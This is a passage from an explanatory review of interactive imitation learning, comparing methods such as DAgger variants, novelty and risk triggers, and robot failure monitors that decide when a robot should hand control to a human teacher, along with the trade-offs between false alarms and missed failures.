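Stored advice can also replace some of the teacher's work. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) stores each advised action with a compressed summary of the 16 states leading up to it. When no new advice is available, the student looks for stored summaries that closely resemble its current one. It retrieves up to five of the best matches and, if their actions roughly agree, uses the majority action, or the average if actions are continuous. It reuses a match 80% of the time early in training and less often later.

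The summaries come from a network that learned to predict the teacher's actions, so two states count as similar if they call for similar actions, even if they look different. In MuJoCo Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, a student that could reuse advice only when a state repeated exactly never reused any, while a student using the new method reused advice at least about 120,000 times. Students learned faster early on in all four tasks. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the extra teacher data used to train the network.

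Old advice can hurt the student later in training. In one continuous control task, the student's reward fell in later episodes, probably because the student was averaging actions that no longer suited it. In Ant, a looser similarity requirement sped up early learning but prevented the student from settling on a good policy. This method has no trigger for new advice, since the simulated teacher gives it at a fixed frequency of 0.5. An engineer could combine the method with advice novelty by reusing an old answer when there is a good match and otherwise asking the teacher. Liang and Cruz did not test this combination.

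### From single actions to takeovers

Behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains the student on a fixed set of demonstrations, so the student has no examples for the states its own errors lead to. DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, addresses this by collecting the teacher's actions in states the student reaches. The teacher supplies an action at every step, and the system carries out either that action or the student's, chosen by a weighted coin toss. After each round, the student retrains on all the collected data.

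Human teachers find it awkward when control keeps switching between them and the student. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people need to feel the effect of their own steering to steer well. With repeated switching, a driver experiences something like a delay in the steering wheel and begins to overcorrect, which spoils the training data.

In Kelly and colleagues' "human-gated" version of DAgger, a person watches the car, takes over when it seems to be in danger, steers it back to safety and presses a button to return control. The system records training data only during these takeovers. When weaving between parked cars, the resulting policies left the road and crashed less often than DAgger's after a similar amount of training data. They warn that the method doesn't suit tasks where a person can't spot danger quickly. The person must also watch the whole time.

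EnsembleDAgger, by Menda and colleagues, automatically decides whether the student or the teacher acts. The student is an ensemble of policies, and the teacher acts if the policies disagree too much with one another or if their average action is too far from the teacher's. Kelly and colleagues give a reason to expect the policies to disagree in dangerous places as well as unfamiliar ones. Expert drivers avoid risky places, so the demonstrations contain little data about them. But a place can be rare in the demonstrations without being risky. EnsembleDAgger also has a practical drawback, which is that the teacher must provide an action at every step so that the system can decide whether to use it.

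Kelly and colleagues used the same kind of disagreement score, which they call "doubt," and based the detector's threshold on the person's judgment. Their system recorded the doubt each time the driver took over, then averaged the last quarter of those values to get the threshold. They used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, but suggested that a deployed car could hand over to a more cautious controller when doubt rises above it.

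Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, started from an earlier method called SafeDAgger. It trains a classifier to predict whether the student's action would differ too much from the teacher's, so it doesn't need the teacher to act at every step. But it also uses the classifier to decide when to return control, and a premature "safe" prediction can end a takeover almost at once. Hoque and colleagues measured the cost to the teacher as

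B = L · C + D

where C is the number of context switches in either direction, L is the time each one takes and D is the number of actions the teacher performs. Suppose a switch takes as long as five actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 5 × 20 + 20 = 120 units of time, while two takeovers of ten actions each cost 5 × 4 + 20 = 40. The teacher performs 20 actions in both cases.

LazyDAgger therefore makes takeovers longer. Once the teacher is in control, the system compares the student's proposed action with the teacher's real one instead of relying on the classifier's prediction. It returns control only when the difference falls below a second threshold, lower than the one for starting a takeover. It also adds random noise to the teacher's actions so that the student sees more ways of recovering. In three simulated movement tasks, LazyDAgger needed about 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger.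 In a simulated fabric-smoothing task, it again needed fewer switches, but the teacher performed more actions, so the method saves time there only if switching is slow enough.

### How RND-DAgger works

Comparing actions assumes that the teacher has one right action for each state. A human may pass a pillar on the left one day and on the right the next, and the system would then register a disagreement even though the student is driving well. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, avoid the comparison. Their method, RND-DAgger, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, calls the teacher when the state is unfamiliar, whatever action the student intends. It works as follows:

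1. The teacher records some demonstrations. The student learns to copy them, and a random-network-distillation predictor trains on the same states.
2. The system measures the average novelty score on this training data and multiplies it by a constant to get the threshold λ. The constant was 2 in all three of the researchers' tasks.
3. The student acts, and the system computes a novelty score at every step. In some tasks the detector also receives the last few states, because a car near a wall is in trouble only if it is heading toward the wall.
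4. If the score exceeds λ, the teacher takes over. The system adds each state and teacher action to the training data.
5. The teacher stays in control until W steps in a row have scored at or below λ. Any score above λ restarts the count.
6. After the teacher has supplied a set number of actions, the student retrains on all the data collected so far, the predictor retrains on the same data, and the next round begins with a new λ.

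Suppose the delivery robot bumps into a mail cart and ends up facing a wall. The average training score is 0.010, so λ is 0.020, and W is 3.

| Step | Novelty score | Familiar steps in a row | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | not counted | robot |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0 | operator |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0 | operator |
| 4 | 0.015 | 1 | operator |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0 | operator |
| 6 | 0.016 | 1 | operator |
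| 7 | 0.013 | 2 | operator |
| 8 | 0.011 | 3 | operator |
| 9 | 0.012 | not counted | robot |

Without the wait, the robot would have regained control at step 4, lost it at step 5 and regained it at step 6. The operator would have had two short takeovers instead of one longer one.

Only the teacher's steps enter the training data, so RND-DAgger's reference set consists of states for which the teacher has supplied an action, which resembles advice novelty. A poster that the robot drives past every day stays unfamiliar unless the operator is driving at the time. But once the operator has shown the robot how to open the glass door, both the policy and the detector train on those examples. The detector may learn faster than the policy, so the door can count as familiar before the robot can open it.

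### What the experiments found

Biré and colleagues tested RND-DAgger on three tasks, with eight runs per method. RaceCar is a driving game in which the car must complete a lap. In Maze, a game character walks to a randomly chosen goal. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that has to run fast. Programs acted as the teacher in the main tests, and the researchers tuned each method's settings for the best final performance. A switch is one takeover by the teacher.

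| Method | RaceCar success | Switches | HalfCheetah reward | Switches | Maze success | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 0.883 | none | 2,455 | none | 0.367 | none |
| DAgger | 0.940 | not reported | 2,343 | not reported | 0.450 | not reported |
| LazyDAgger | 0.939 | 3,437 | 2,314 | 312 | 0.575 | 1,238 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.952 | 2,785 | 2,489 | 1,452 | 0.626 | 2,871 |
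| RND-DAgger | 0.944 | 368 | 2,490 | 708 | 0.717 | 1,214 |

On RaceCar, RND-DAgger was about as successful as EnsembleDAgger with roughly an eighth as many switches. The difference, 0.944 against 0.952, is smaller than the variation between runs. On Maze, RND-DAgger had the highest success rate and switched about as rarely as LazyDAgger. HalfCheetah is a weak test of the quality of the help, because plain behavioral cloning did almost as well as the best interactive method. There, LazyDAgger switched less than half as often as RND-DAgger. Biré and colleagues attribute this to the simulated teacher, which acts consistently and so makes comparing actions reliable.

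This comparison uses a simplified LazyDAgger that has no classifier and compares the student's action with the teacher's at every step. A program can easily supply an action at every step, but a person can't, so the table doesn't show how much of a human teacher's time LazyDAgger would have used.

Much of the reduction in switches comes from the wait, which is unrelated to novelty. On HalfCheetah, RND-DAgger made 1,985 switches without the wait and 708 with it. When Biré and colleagues added the same wait to EnsembleDAgger, its switches on Maze fell from 2,871 to 2,034 and its success rose from 0.626 to 0.707, close to RND-DAgger's 0.717. On RaceCar, EnsembleDAgger with the wait made only 77 switches because the teacher was in control almost all the time. A low number of switches can therefore mean either that the student rarely needs help or that it is rarely in control.

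The teacher's total time is a better measure of the burden. Biré and colleagues converted the number of steps on which the teacher had to supply an action into minutes:

| Method | RaceCar | HalfCheetah | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND-DAgger | 27.8 | 6.6 | 27.0 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 52.3 | 11.8 | 85.7 |
| EnsembleDAgger with the wait | 30.4 | 7.4 | 80.2 |

On Maze, the saving is large even compared with the improved EnsembleDAgger. On the other two tasks, most of the saving disappears when both methods use the wait. The novelty score's remaining advantage is that the teacher doesn't have to act while the student is in control.

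One test on RaceCar compared RND-DAgger with the human-gated method, using a human expert. The two performed about equally well with a similar number of demonstrations, but RND-DAgger took much less of the expert's time. Nobody had to watch the student drive, so the game could run faster than normal until the detector triggered a request for help. This is the most direct evidence that a novelty trigger can replace a human supervisor in deciding when to step in, though it comes from a single game.

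The detector's requests for help also looked sensible, since they were concentrated in two places on the track that caused most of the failures, one of them an obstacle just after a ramp. But in the example that Biré and colleagues illustrate, the alarm comes after the car has hit a wall and ended up in an unfamiliar position. The teacher then showed it how to get back on the track. That is useful in training, since a simulated crash does no damage and the student needs to learn how to recover. An alarm this late would be less useful to a real delivery robot at the top of a staircase, which needs help before it falls.

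Biré and colleagues list the need for immediate takeover as a limitation of RND-DAgger. A person who has been doing something else can't safely take the wheel of a moving car within one time step, so they suggest predicting trouble early enough to warn the teacher. LazyDAgger assumes that the task can pause during the handover, which is reasonable for a robot folding fabric and often for a delivery robot. RND-DAgger also hasn't been tested on camera images. Its detector received between 18 and a few hundred numbers per state, such as positions, speeds and distances to obstacles. Biré and colleagues expect the noisy-television problem to be a challenge with richer observations.

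### When the teacher should let go

The rule for returning control to the student can matter as much as the rule for taking it. RND-DAgger returns control after W familiar steps in a row. But familiar states are mostly the ones the teacher visits, so a competent teacher soon meets this condition by driving normally. The teacher has then recovered from the problem, but the student may still be unable to continue. At the elevator, the operator might line the robot up perfectly, and the robot might then get control back just before the gap, which it has never crossed reliably.

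LazyDAgger's rule checks the student more directly, because the operator keeps control until the robot proposes nearly the same actions. The operator would probably keep control at the elevator gap. Beside a pillar, though, the operator might keep control for too long if they tend to pass on the left and the robot tends to pass on the right. ThriftyDAgger, a later method by Hoque and colleagues, adds a risk estimate to the decisions about when the operator takes control and when the robot gets it back.

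A simpler choice, as in the experiments Plaut describes, is not to return control until the next episode. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) does this for a car learning to change lanes on a simulated highway. Its trigger is a safety cost based on the time gap to nearby vehicles:

c = max(0, 1 − d/(1.2 · v))

Here d is the distance to the other vehicle in meters, v is the car's speed in meters per second, and 1.2 seconds is the time gap considered safe. At 20 meters per second the safe distance is 24 meters, so a distance of 12 meters gives a cost of 0.5. If the cost exceeds a threshold τ, the teacher drives from the next step until the end of the episode. This produces long, coherent demonstrations, but the student gets no practice after that point. The researchers suggest that returning control sooner might help the student become independent.

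The threshold also changes as the student learns. After each round of training, the system compares the teacher's recent share of the driving, r̂, with a reference share, r*, and updates the threshold within fixed limits:

τ_new = τ + 0.5 · (r* − r̂)

With r* at 5%, a round in which the teacher drove 1% of the time raises the threshold by 0.02, giving the student more freedom. A round in which the teacher drove 25% of the time lowers it by 0.10, so the teacher steps in more readily. The teacher therefore supervises a struggling student more closely and steps back once the student becomes safe, with no fixed limit on how much the teacher drives. This could be expensive if the teacher were a person. In medium traffic, replacing this adaptive scheme with a fixed one raised the share of test episodes that ended in a crash from 1% to 6%.

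This trigger fires when the car tailgates in a familiar lane, which a novelty score would miss, and does not fire when the car passes a strange billboard on an empty road. But it works only because the engineers could write a formula for highway danger in advance. A novelty score needs no such formula, which makes it more attractive in a building with glass doors, mail carts and other hazards that nobody thought to list.

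## Which familiar states need help, and which novel ones do not?

The student can cope or fail in both familiar and novel states. The delivery robot gives an example of each of the four combinations.

| | Robot copes | Robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar state | An ordinary corridor | The gap at the elevator's edge |
| Novel state | A Christmas tree in a wide lobby | A new type of glass door |

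A trigger that uses only novelty works correctly for the corridor and the glass door, but it fails to request help at the elevator and requests it unnecessarily at the tree.

A novelty detector can often miss familiar states that need help and flag novel ones that don't. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran a simulated robot arm 1,400 times after altering the camera angle, lighting, background, instructions, object layout or starting pose, or adding image noise. The arm succeeded in 751 runs and failed in 649. Their detector recognized altered scenes well, with an AUROC of 0.945, but even a perfect detector would have raised false alarms on the successful runs, which were more than half of the total.

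*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) gives success rates for both familiar and altered setups. The last column of the table below shows how often a perfect novelty detector would predict the outcome correctly if the two kinds of setup were equally common. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Simulated task | Success, familiar setup | Success, altered setup | Correct predictions from novelty |
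|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks into boxes | 89% | 57% | 66% |
| Placing a block in a target area | 60% | 36% | 62% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object into position | 40% | 29% | 56% |

These figures classify whole runs by how they start. A run that begins in a familiar setup can still drift into unfamiliar states.

### Familiar states where the student fails

Hoque and colleagues call a part of a task a "bottleneck" if it leaves little room for error, such as bringing a fork to someone's mouth. The student may have seen many demonstrations of it, so its novelty is low, but a nearly correct action still fails. Comparing the student's action with the teacher's doesn't reliably identify bottlenecks either, because a large difference can be harmless when a gripper is moving through open air but not when it is closing on an object.

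Their method, ThriftyDAgger, therefore adds a risk estimate. A network learns a success value Q(s, a), roughly the probability that the robot will complete the task if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy π. The risk is

risk(s) = 1 − Q(s, π(s))

The network learns by moving Q(s_t, a_t) toward 1 if s_t is a goal state, and otherwise toward γ · Q(s_{t+1}, π(s_{t+1})). Here γ is 0.9999, so a distant goal counts for slightly less. The engineer only needs to supply a test of whether the task is complete. The network trains on the human's takeovers and the robot's attempts, and keeps training as the robot's policy changes.

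Suppose the delivery robot crosses the elevator gap in 60% of its attempts and nearly always completes the delivery afterward, so its risk at the gap is about 0.4. If it lines up so badly that only one attempt in ten succeeds, the risk rises to 0.9, and once it is inside the elevator, the risk falls almost to 0. The risk is already about 0.4 in the easy corridor leading to the elevator, because the success value covers the rest of the delivery, including the gap. The threshold therefore has to be above 0.4 for the robot to call the operator at the gap but not in the corridor.

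ThriftyDAgger calls the human if

novelty(s) > δ or risk(s) > β

Hoque and colleagues set the novelty and risk thresholds so that about 1% of the states the robot had previously visited would exceed each one. In their main test, novelty triggered takeovers on 1.15% of steps and risk on another 0.79%, so the combined rate was nearly twice the target for each signal.

With the "or" rule, the student calls the teacher if a state is either novel or estimated to be risky, so the risk estimate makes a difference only in familiar states, where it is more likely to be accurate. A network that learned success values in one building has no basis for estimating the risk of a new type of glass door, and may give it a low risk by accident. Even in familiar-looking states, the estimate can miss goal misgeneralization, in which the student pursues a wrong goal that coincided with the right one in training.

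*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a learned monitor that failed outside its training data. In a physical task with two cups, the monitor detected every attempt that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first. Attempts that failed on the first cup ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned about. The operator stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in those attempts showed the failure, which left the monitor few examples of failure to learn from.

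### Testing novelty and risk separately

The main test of ThriftyDAgger was a simulated peg-insertion task, in which a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. Grasping and placing the ring are both bottlenecks. Each interactive method started with 30 human demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps, with a person taking over through a keyboard. Hoque and colleagues also trained one version without the novelty signal and one without the risk signal.

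| Method | Success alone | Success with help available | Human actions in training takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 4,153 |
| Without novelty | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 2,555 |
| Without risk | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 936 |
| HG-DAgger (human decides) | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1,705 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 996 |

The 24-point gap between 73 and 49 has a margin of error of about 13 points, because each method had only 100 trials. The action totals are also consistent with a single training run per method, so some of the gap may be luck in training. With only 20 trials each, the difference between 20 and 18 successes is no real evidence that risk helps when a human is on call. If the two versions were equally good, both failures would occur in the same version about half the time. The difference between 20 and 12 is much harder to explain by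 chance.

The complete version also received more than four times as many human actions in takeovers as the version without the risk estimate, partly because that estimate also delays the return of control. The complete version's higher success rate could therefore come partly from the amount of help rather than its timing. But timing clearly matters too. Behavioral cloning succeeded in only 24 of 100 trials after training on 4,004 demonstrated actions, while the version without the risk estimate succeeded in 49 with 3,623 human actions in total.

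Results were more mixed on a second simulated task, stacking one block on another. Without help, the complete version succeeded in 52 of 100 trials, the version without risk in 31, and the version without novelty in 8. LazyDAgger succeeded in 40, more than either reduced version. The version without novelty may have done badly because it relied on risk estimates in states far from their training data. It also called the human only 37 times during training, compared with 153 for the complete version, so it may have had too little help.

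Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. The participants played a memory card game until a robot called for help. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots and couldn't play.

| Method | Tasks completed | Takeovers | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
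| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | no game |

Participants found SafeDAgger frustrating because it kept asking for their help in very similar states. The study supports ThriftyDAgger as a whole, since its robots completed more tasks while taking less of each person's attention. The study did not test ThriftyDAgger without its novelty signal or without its risk signal, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

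In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) argue that a learned failure predictor needs examples of failure, which may be too dangerous to collect, and that many triggers need retraining or recalibration as the student changes. They instead use a general model, trained in advance on many tasks, to estimate the robot's progress on the task from camera images and a written instruction. The robot calls for help if its estimated progress falls sharply or stops rising.

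Li and colleagues measured their trigger's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs it flags and the share of successful runs it doesn't flag. At its best setting, the trigger scored at least 0.96 on each of four simulated tasks, higher than ThriftyDAgger and four other methods. It would detect that a delivery robot was stuck at the elevator gap, no matter how often the robot had been there. But it can't detect a problem until progress has stalled, so it may call the operator only after a wheel has jammed.

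### Novel states where the student copes

Römer and colleagues worked on the opposite error, the false alarm at the Christmas tree. Their method, FIPER, is for policies that generate a short sequence of future actions by random sampling. It can therefore draw many possible sequences for the same state and check whether they agree. It works as follows:

1. Random network distillation gives a novelty score based on the policy's hidden features. The predictor trains only on successful runs.
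2. The system draws between 30 and 256 action sequences, depending on the task. For each future step, it sorts the sampled actions into bins and computes the entropy of their spread across the bins, using base-2 logarithms so that the unit is bits. It adds up the entropies of all the steps in the sequence.
3. It sums each score over a window of recent decisions, so that a single odd camera image is less likely to cause an alarm.
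4. It predicts failure only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

Entropy measures uncertainty better than variance when there are several good options. Suppose half of the delivery robot's samples steer left around a pillar (−1) and half steer right (+1). The variance is 1 and the entropy is 1 bit. At the glass door, the samples spread evenly across eight bins between −1 and +1, so the variance is about 0.33 and the entropy is 3 bits. The robot is more confused at the door, which has the higher entropy despite its lower variance.

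The robot passes the Christmas tree without calling anyone, because the tree is novel but all the sampled actions are "forward". At the glass door, both scores are high and the robot calls the operator. But when low sun shines through the door and the robot confidently mistakes the door for an open corridor, the entropy is low and FIPER doesn't call the operator, though a trigger based on novelty alone would have.

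Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on the three simulated tasks above and two physical ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. The results table gives balanced accuracy. The best earlier method varies by task, but the average in the last column is for the single earlier method with the highest average across tasks.

| Task | FIPER | Novelty alone | Entropy alone | Best earlier method |
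|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Placing a block | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Pushing the T | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding the rope | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Pushing the chair | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

FIPER was the most consistent method, but in the simulated tasks it barely outperformed entropy alone. Nearly all the benefit of adding novelty came from the two physical tasks, which had only 20 test runs each. For every method, the researchers chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

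They then compared requiring both signals ("and") with accepting either one ("or"). They also tried three kinds of threshold, all based on scores from successful runs. The constant threshold stays the same during a run, while the "band" and time-varying thresholds change as the run proceeds. The constant and band thresholds use conformal prediction, a statistical method for limiting false alarms. The time-varying threshold is the most sensitive of the three.

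| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs | Average alarm time (share of maximum run length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| And | band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| And | time-varying | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Or | constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Or | band | 98% | 82% | 0.08 |
| Or | time-varying | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

Römer and colleagues take the 91% as evidence that most failures combine unfamiliar observations with uncertain actions. But at the same thresholds, 35% of successful runs also showed both signs. With stricter thresholds, the "and" rule missed 28% to 41% of failures. Of the two rules that caught about nine failures in ten, the "and" rule raised far fewer false alarms, but the "or" rule warned earlier.

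### Using successful runs as the reference set

FIPER's novelty score was higher on average in failed runs from familiar setups than in successful runs from altered ones. This is probably because its detector compares states only with those from successful runs. A robot that has dropped a block is in a state that successful runs rarely contain, even if the table looks ordinary.

The same choice could help at the elevator. The delivery robot has lined up badly with the gap hundreds of times, so these states look familiar when compared with all its training data. If engineers keep only successful crossings in the reference set, a bad approach becomes novel and the detector can flag it.

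*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) bases its method, FAIL-Detect, on this idea. The method treats a failure as a departure from successful runs and needs no examples of failure. The most consistent of the scores tried in the paper uses a network that learns to turn familiar observations into ordinary random noise z. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce a z far from zero, so the score is ‖z‖². The alarm threshold changes during the run.

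Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a physical robot, with the best score chosen for each case. In the examples Xu and colleagues show, the alarms coincided with visible failures, such as a part slipping out of the gripper.

The physical tests also showed how this approach can fail in novel settings. In one test, a robot that had trained with white and gray towels had to clean up a spill with a green one. In another, it had to fold a crumpled towel next to a spatula it had never seen. With thresholds based only on familiar runs, most scores flagged most of the runs in these settings, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that the successful runs were often slow or jerky, so perhaps some should count as failures. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new setting worked better, but a robot has no such runs when it first enters that setting.

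### Erratic behavior and confident failure

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced Sentinel, a monitor with separate detectors for two kinds of failure. One detects erratic behavior, such as a robot switching back and forth between two ways around an obstacle. The other detects when a robot behaves consistently but fails to make progress, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. Agia (2026) describes the system in more detail in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*.

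STAC detects erratic behavior by comparing a robot's successive plans. If the robot plans 16 steps ahead, carries out eight and then plans again, the last eight steps of the old plan overlap with the first eight of the new one. STAC draws many samples of each plan, measures how much the two sets differ over the shared steps and adds up these differences during the run. It doesn't compare the scene with past scenes, so an unfamiliar object such as a Christmas tree matters only if it makes the robot's plans unstable.

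The progress detector is a vision-language model, which can answer written questions about images. It receives the time limit, a description of the task and a video of the run so far, and classifies the run as failing or not. In Agia's tests, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is too slow to prevent a collision but usually fast enough when the robot is stuck. Sentinel stops the robot if either detector raises an alarm.

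In one simulated task, two robots had to close a box whose size differed from those in training, and they succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared image features with familiar runs flagged every successful run. STAC flagged only 7% of the successful runs and caught 99% of the failures. In tests where the robots mostly failed by making no progress, STAC alone caught 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but also increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. In a physical chair-pushing test with ten failed and ten successful runs, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm.

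STAC did much worse in the tests by Römer and colleagues, catching 9% of failures in sorting, 35% in block placing and 49% in pushing the T. There are several good ways to do each of these tasks, and a robot's plans can change abruptly when it commits to one, even in a successful run. The researchers also replaced STAC's running total with a sum over recent steps. They argue that a running total detects failures mostly because failed runs last longer, which would make it much less useful as an early warning.

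### Why some triggers use "or" and others "and"

ThriftyDAgger and Sentinel call for help if either signal is high, while FIPER requires both to be high. One explanation is that they were designed to avoid different errors. Suppose each signal catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 20% of successful runs, and that their errors are independent. Calling for help when either signal is high catches 96% of failures but raises false alarms on 36% of successful runs. Requiring both reduces false alarms to 4% of successful runs but catches 64% of failures.

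Römer and colleagues support this explanation. They recommend the "or" version of FIPER when a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment. They point out that in a warehouse where a misplaced object does little harm, each false alarm wastes the time of the person who has to check it. ThriftyDAgger is mainly used in training, where an unnecessary takeover at least gives the student another demonstration.

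But fear of different errors doesn't fully explain the choice between "and" and "or". Sentinel was also designed to raise few false alarms, yet it uses "or" because its detectors look for different failures. If one detected only erratic robots and the other only stuck ones, an "and" rule would catch neither. ThriftyDAgger uses "or" for a similar reason. Requiring both novelty and risk would leave the robot without help at the elevator, which is familiar, and would make help at the glass door depend on a risk estimate that isn't reliable there. FIPER's signals are more like two imperfect signs of the same problem, a policy that is no longer acting reliably, so it makes sense to check one against the other by requiring both.

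Reward-DAgger uses both "and" and "or" in the same trigger. To detect a sharp loss of progress, it requires the estimate to be falling steadily and to have fallen by a minimum amount, because a tiny fluctuation can look like a steady fall. It joins this test to the one for stalled progress with "or", because a dropped object and a repeatedly missed grasp are different failures. The consequences of a miss and a false alarm are the same throughout, so they can't explain why Li and colleagues used "and" in one place and "or" in the other.

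This suggests a rule for all four cases in the opening table. The robot calls the operator if the state is familiar and risky, or if it is novel and the robot's actions are uncertain. With accurate signals, the robot would get help at the elevator and the ordinary glass door but not in the corridor or at the Christmas tree. Neither Hoque and colleagues nor Römer and colleagues tested this combination.

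*VLA-Scope* could help identify novel states that don't need help, because it estimates the risk of failure once its detector classifies the starting scene as novel. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on held-out tasks, this estimate had an AUROC of 0.85 after 60 actions. But training the risk model required failed as well as successful runs in altered scenes. The system also gives no risk score for scenes it classifies as familiar, including 39% of those with an altered object layout.

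The combined rule would still miss the sunlit glass door, where the robot is confident but wrong. If a collision there would be much worse than an unnecessary call, the engineer may prefer to have the robot call for help whenever a state is novel and accept the false alarms at the tree.

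## What does each kind of mistake cost, and where should the threshold sit?

Whether a robot should put up with false alarms at the Christmas tree to avoid a collision at the glass door depends on what each would cost. Suppose the student fails with probability p if it carries on alone, and the teacher fails with probability q if it takes over. A failure costs L, and asking costs c whatever happens afterward. Carrying on then has an expected cost of pL, and asking has an expected cost of qL + c. Asking is cheaper when

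(p − q)L > c

or, dividing by L, when p > q + c/L.

For the delivery robot, we can measure both requests and failures in minutes of the operator's time. Say a request takes 1 minute, a jammed wheel takes 100, and the operator fails 1% of the time. The robot should then ask when its own chance of failure is above 2%. At the elevator gap, where it fails on 40% of its attempts, asking takes 1 minute and saves an average of 39 minutes of dealing with jams. In an easy corridor, where it fails 0.5% of the time, asking would take a minute and make failure slightly more likely.

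If a fall down the stairs counts as a loss of 10,000 minutes, the robot should ask whenever its chance of failure is above 1.01%. As the loss L grows, the time c spent on asking becomes negligible by comparison, and the robot should ask wherever the teacher is even slightly safer. A good operator could be safer almost everywhere, so the operator's time becomes the limit. An operator with 20 robots keeps the others waiting while answering one call, so c rises with the number of requests.

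A large L doesn't justify asking a teacher who is less reliable than the robot. In the flooded basement, which is new to both the robot and the operator, the robot might fail half the time and the operator 60% of the time. Asking would then increase the expected damage, and the increase grows with L. Stopping would be better than asking or continuing alone, if the robot can do so safely.

A novelty score doesn't measure any of these four quantities. At best, it is evidence that p is high. If the situation is also new to the teacher, q may be just as high.

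### Measuring whether help would help

A monitor that predicts every failure is still useless if it fires too late for anyone to prevent them. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore evaluates monitors together with the interventions they trigger. The method restores saved states of a robot policy, measures whether particular actions can still rescue the task, and compares interventions by the cost of completing the task.

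In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) built a similar comparison into the trigger. Their robot explores unfamiliar ground and can ask a remote operator to place a waypoint. A network trained on past missions predicts how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it will make after help, and these predictions shape a policy for when to ask. Twenty people each supervised a four-legged robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking its object detections. The study's fixed rule called them when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

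| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The differences in the two alert rows are barely statistically significant, and the learned rule differs from the fixed one in more than its estimate of helpfulness. The simulations better isolate the effect of that estimate. When the network learned to predict helpfulness as well as the robot's own progress, the area explored in the 10 seconds after an alert rose from 11.2 to 15.0 m² with simulated experts and from 8.1 to 12.0 m² with simulated novices. The total area explored with novices hardly changed.

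### Why most requests can be false alarms

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 steps need help, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It makes 18 correct requests, misses 2 steps and raises 49 false alarms, because 5% of 980 is 49. Only 18 of its 67 requests, or 27%, are correct. Researchers who study alarms call this share the positive predictive value:

share correct = correct requests / (correct requests + false alarms)

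The share falls as needed help becomes rarer, even though the detector stays the same.

| Steps needing help per 1,000 | Correct requests | False alarms | Misses | Share correct | Break-even cost of a failure, in requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 10 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 2 | 27% | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 8% | 12 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 0.1 | 1.8% | 57 |

The last column applies the cost rule under the assumptions that the student fails on every step that needs help and on no others, and that the teacher never fails. The chance that the student fails on a flagged step then equals the share of flags that are correct, so answering a flag is worthwhile if L/c is more than 1 divided by that share. Even the flags in the bottom row can be worth answering for a robot near a staircase, where a fall could make L very large relative to c.

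Training the student makes its alarm less informative. A robot that improves from 20 troubled steps to 1 per 1,000 still raises about 50 false alarms per 1,000 steps. For half of its requests to be correct, the detector would then have to flag only 0.09% of the harmless steps instead of 5%.

Several false alarms in a row can lead to a single call, though. If the robot's false alarms come seven at a time, as they did at the Christmas tree, the operator gets 7 unnecessary calls instead of 49 over 1,000 steps, or five deliveries.

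### What a miss and a false alarm do

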